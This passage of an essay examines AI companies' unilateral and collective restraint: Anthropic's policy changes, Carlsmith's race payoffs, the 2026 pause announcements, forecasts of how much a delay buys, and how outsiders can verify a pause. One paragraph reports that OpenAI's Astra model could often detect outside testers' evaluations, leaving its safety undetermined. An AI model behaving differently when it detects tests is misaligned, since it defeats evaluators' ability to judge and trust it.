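Williams and Freund partly defend Anthropic by noting that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, so its commitments were always conditional in principle. In 2023 the clause covered only an emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, a condition that ordinary competition could easily meet. Their defence therefore works better for the later policy than for the 2023 one, which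 people could reasonably read as a promise to pause even while competitors carried on. Williams and Freund also say that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0, but they came to think that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic would not honour. If the company had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and been tempted to argue that its own models added little risk. This is a good reason to be open rather than pretend, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. Williams and Freund suggest further promises it could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

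They also argue that if the obstacle is a collective action problem, as Anthropic says, the company should press harder for regulation than it has. In Kahn's terms, a developer that gives up unilateral restraint because a collective scheme is needed still has a collectivisation duty.

The new policy also changes Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong safeguards and might weaken them if competitors did less. It now plans weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. If two evenly matched developers both followed the old policy, each would start with strong safeguards and have no reason to weaken them. If both followed the new one, each could wait indefinitely for the other to do more.

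The old rule also has a weakness, because one careless developer can release all the others from their commitments. OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. Since 2025, it has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

### Carlsmith's race

Whether a developer should wait for its rivals depends on what it would do if it knew they were going slowly. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, discusses this in an essay on restraining AI development. He distinguishes *individual* restraint, which one actor can undertake alone, from *collective* restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or some other interaction between them.

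A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using the time for safety work without falling behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic did something like this when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead. A developer can also drop out of the race and let others pass it.

Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out of the race, each corresponding to a different moral argument. A developer might hope to reduce the pressure on others to race, which is an argument from expected difference. It might want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, which resembles the generalisation argument. Or it might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. This last reason is close to Williams's view that people have a special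 responsibility for their own acts.

To illustrate the case for collective restraint, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In this example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it and the rival does not, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

Extinction counts as 0, and survival in a world that the first country leads counts as 1. If the rival goes slowly, the first country gets 0.5 on average by rushing, while going slowly too gets it 0.9 times the value of a world in which the two share power. Going slowly is therefore better if that world is worth more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

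The table gives the first country's average payoffs if it values a world led by its rival at 0.5 and a shared world at 0.75. If both countries rush, each is assumed to be equally likely to win.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First country goes slowly** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **First country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first country should do whatever it expects its rival to do, as in the assurance game. With these numbers, it should go slowly if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a race.

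The result depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose the first country still values a shared world halfway between winning and losing. If it values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that similarly concludes that agreement gets harder as the winner's advantage grows. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies the largest possible advantage.

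Carlsmith also considers the possibility that racing adds a second risk to the one the rival creates. Suppose both countries would build superintelligence if both raced, and that the two systems could fail independently. Humanity would then have a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4), compared with 40% if the first country held back. Holding back alone would be better for the first country as long as a world led by its rival was worth more than half as much as one it led itself. The replacement argument fails in this case, even though the rival goes ahead, because the first country's system would add to the danger from the rival's system instead of replacing it.

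None of this reasoning gives a developer cause to hold back if it thinks the risk is imaginary. Such a developer will rush ahead regardless of what others do and would not want an agreement. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where a government can already bind every company, than about restraint between countries. Even within one country, he fears that some ways of enforcing restraint would concentrate too much power.

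### The statements of 2026

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog objects that the company would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would refuse. The pledge resembles the mill owner's promise to stop if everyone has to.

In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. They wrote that the world lacks these tools, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces their statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,224 people had signed it when he published it.

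The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that people should create the means of restraint before they need it, which is a collectivisation duty. Mowshowitz praises the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and starting one, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is already necessary can still support preparing. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to control the rate of progress. The letter was easy for the companies to support because it asked the government to act and required nothing of them.

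Amodei went further in September and called for developers to slow down. According to The New Indian Express, he proposed that they first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, with an exemption from competition law. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with China.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, and that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The companies talked as if they were in an assurance game, but the governments that could have provided the assurance did not offer it.

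On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was restraining its own AI development, which Amodei (2026) presents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* alongside proposals for federal legislation. The company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to research how to make future models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public for the time being.

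Amodei still opposed a full pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

That last promise goes beyond the replacement argument. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build powerful AI safely, its rivals might still try, and stopping would not necessarily prevent a disaster. A promise to stop anyway seems to depend on either the hope of persuading others or the belief that one must not cause a catastrophe oneself, whatever others do. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find out in time that the company cannot build AI safely, or to stop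 if he does.

OpenAI responded within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI had also paused alone earlier that year, stopping its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it could often detect their tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause achieves less if the company goes ahead without the evidence it paused to collect.

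### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group's model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep improving its methods and use them once training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

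| Restraint | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One six-week pretraining delay** | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| **14-day wait for each new model** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| **14-day wait for each new model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| **14-day wait for each new model** | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
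| **60-day wait for each new model** | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The short wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it is repeated for each new model. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays them by much less than its full length. The 14-day estimates are based on Anthropic keeping the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but the company has adopted it only as an experiment.

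Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are very uncertain. They also come from closely related models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

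If a rival would reach the same capabilities soon afterwards, Anthropic's delay may postpone the danger by even less. But the estimates measure only time, and Anthropic is using the six weeks to protect its model weights and improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and human values and intentions. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are to follow. These changes could lower the risk from Anthropic's own models even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

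The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the restraint Amodei proposes is far too small. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and had taken Amodei to be proposing a reduction to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrects this to 85 and insists that the driver should stop. The comparison is persuasive for the industry as a whole, but when applied to one company it leaves out the other developers, who expose the same people to the same danger.

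Lifland also sees a pause as the first step towards an agreement. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to keep the lead. This is limited unilateral restraint, like that of a player who opens an assurance game by cooperating but will not keep cooperating alone indefinitely.

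Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about facts. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If Lifland is right, a company that wants to prevent catastrophe has to judge its restraint mainly by whether it makes an agreement more likely.

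### What a company could achieve by stopping

The case against pausing alone is strongest for a company whose competitors are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead, and with it customers, investors and researchers, perhaps to a less careful rival.

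But a company that fell behind could still be useful. Carlsmith points out that a developer that dropped out could still do safety research and share the results. It could probably devote more of its resources to that research, though it would no longer have the most advanced models to study. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set a good example from second place. He objects that when Anthropic competes to lead, it pushes rivals to move faster as well as to adopt better safety practices.

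Restraint can also spread through hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. This could help spread a safeguard that employees like. A long pause would be harder to spread this way if ambitious researchers preferred to work for companies that had not paused.

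A pause might have its greatest effect as a signal. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic paused because it could not make a model safe enough, people would have good evidence that it took the danger seriously, and this might prompt others to deal with the collective action problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would have much less effect. A pause would be more convincing because it is expensive, which is also why companies are reluctant to stop.

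It is unclear how much Anthropic's November measures cost the company. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the six-week delay. It also doesn't suggest that they saw the delay as a serious loss.

The replacement argument is weaker for the United States as a whole than for one American company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from published methods and train their models on the outputs of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too.

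ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. If American companies instead kept developing models but waited longer to release each one, the lead might not shrink at all. These are only estimates, and Chinese developers might find other ways to advance. Still, they suggest that a government can often restrain its companies before reaching an agreement with a rival state. A single company has less reason to expect that it could hold back and keep its lead, because its nearest American competitors depend less than Chinese developers on copying its work.

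### A pause that outsiders cannot see

Restraint can encourage others only if they believe it is happening. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally due to start or will see when it begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day wait raises a similar problem because it covers capabilities research but not safety research, and Anthropic decides which is which.

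Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it delayed training. In a filing of 26 October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risks, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision well before the November essay. It doesn't show how much research continued during the delay.

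An agreement between rivals would need much better evidence that each side was complying. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A company could therefore claim to have paused and carry on training, and one that did pause might get no credit for it.

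Evaluators inside the companies could reduce this problem. Anthropic recently let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So outsiders can measure a developer's pace, at least roughly, if the developer lets them in. Mowshowitz warns that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A developer that wants its pause to influence others therefore has a reason to give evaluators enough access to confirm it, even at some commercial risk.
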